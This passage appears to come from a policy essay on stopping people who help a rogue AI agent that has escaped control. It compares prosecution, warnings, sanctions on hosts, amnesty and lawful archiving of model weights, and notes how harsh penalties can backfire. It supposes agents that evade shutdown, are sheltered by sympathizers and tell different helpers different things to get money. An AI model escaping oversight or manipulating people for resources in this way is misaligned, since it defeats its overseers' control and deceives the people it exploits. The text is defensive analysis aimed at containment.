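| Helper | Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knowingly helps for pay | Prosecution, frozen money, an offer to inform | Court cases show that it stops individuals; its effect on others is inconsistent |
| Someone who helps without knowing | A warning and an easy way to stop | The British advertisements are encouraging, but they addressed buyers of attacks |
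| A payment firm or bank | Complaints backed by fines | Good evidence that accounts close, mixed evidence that sellers do |
| A host that ignores complaints | Sanctions, legal liability, pressure on its suppliers | Several cases of disruption, often followed by a new name |
| A sympathizer | Persuasion, amnesty, a lawful way to preserve the model | Proposals only |

Prosecutors can charge people who help a rogue agent only if the help is a crime. Paying a server bill for an agent that writes harmless blog posts may not be a crime, and many people can lawfully keep a copy of an openly licensed model. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against somebody who lends a false identity, moves stolen money or knowingly supports an agent that breaks into computers.

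Warnings are the cheapest measure. A useful warning would name the account or device involved, explain how to disconnect it, and make clear that people who come forward won't be punished for an honest mistake. This reassurance matters because a money mule who expects to be arrested has a reason to delete messages that investigators could use.

Sanctions can work on a host's suppliers even when the host is out of reach, as the Stark Industries case showed. They are less suitable for an ordinary cloud company that hosts an agent by accident. In that case, a complaint with good evidence should be enough, and companies that ignore it should be liable.

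An amnesty might persuade some sympathizers to give up an agent. Anyone who handed over its files and keys by a certain date would avoid charges for having sheltered it, and would give investigators information about other copies. Investigators couldn't be sure that the person had kept no copies, so an amnesty would work best on people who already wanted to stop helping the agent.

Fewer people might want to hide a model if there were a lawful way to preserve it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A developer could go further and let an independent archive hold the weights, or let users keep talking to an old model under supervision. If companies did this for all retired models, it wouldn't reward escape, because models that never escaped would be treated the same way.

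Such an archive would probably have satisfied some of the GPT-4o campaigners, but not people who think an agent should be free or that stopping it harms it. Persuading them would mean addressing those beliefs, for example with evidence that the agent tells different helpers different things to get money. No study seems to have tested whether such evidence changes a devoted user's mind.

### When pressure backfires

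Harsh punishment can win public support for an offender. In 2015 a judge sentenced Ross Ulbricht, the founder of Silk Road, to life in prison without parole. His supporters campaigned against the sentence for years and collected hundreds of thousands of signatures. Many of them thought it was excessive, whatever they thought of Silk Road. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. A long sentence for someone who sheltered an AI out of pity could win similar support, including from people who never believed that the AI could feel.

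Collier and colleagues review research suggesting that greater risk can make crime more attractive to some people, because taking the risk brings "street cred" or the pleasure of defying the police. Takedowns can also provoke revenge. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks, probably because Dutch police had led the operation.

These examples don't mean that punishment usually backfires. After the same operation, attacks fell in most of the other countries studied, and Ulbricht couldn't run a market during his more than eleven years in custody. Police can also limit the danger by focusing on helpers who knowingly support serious crimes and being lenient with those who come forward early.

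Harsh penalties would also make some helpers harder to find. Researchers learned about Spiral Personas and the GPT-4o campaign because users posted openly about what they were doing and why. If keeping a copy of a forbidden model carried a long prison sentence, some people would delete theirs, but others would keep the file and stop talking about it. Investigators would then lose one of the few ways to find them before they restarted the model.
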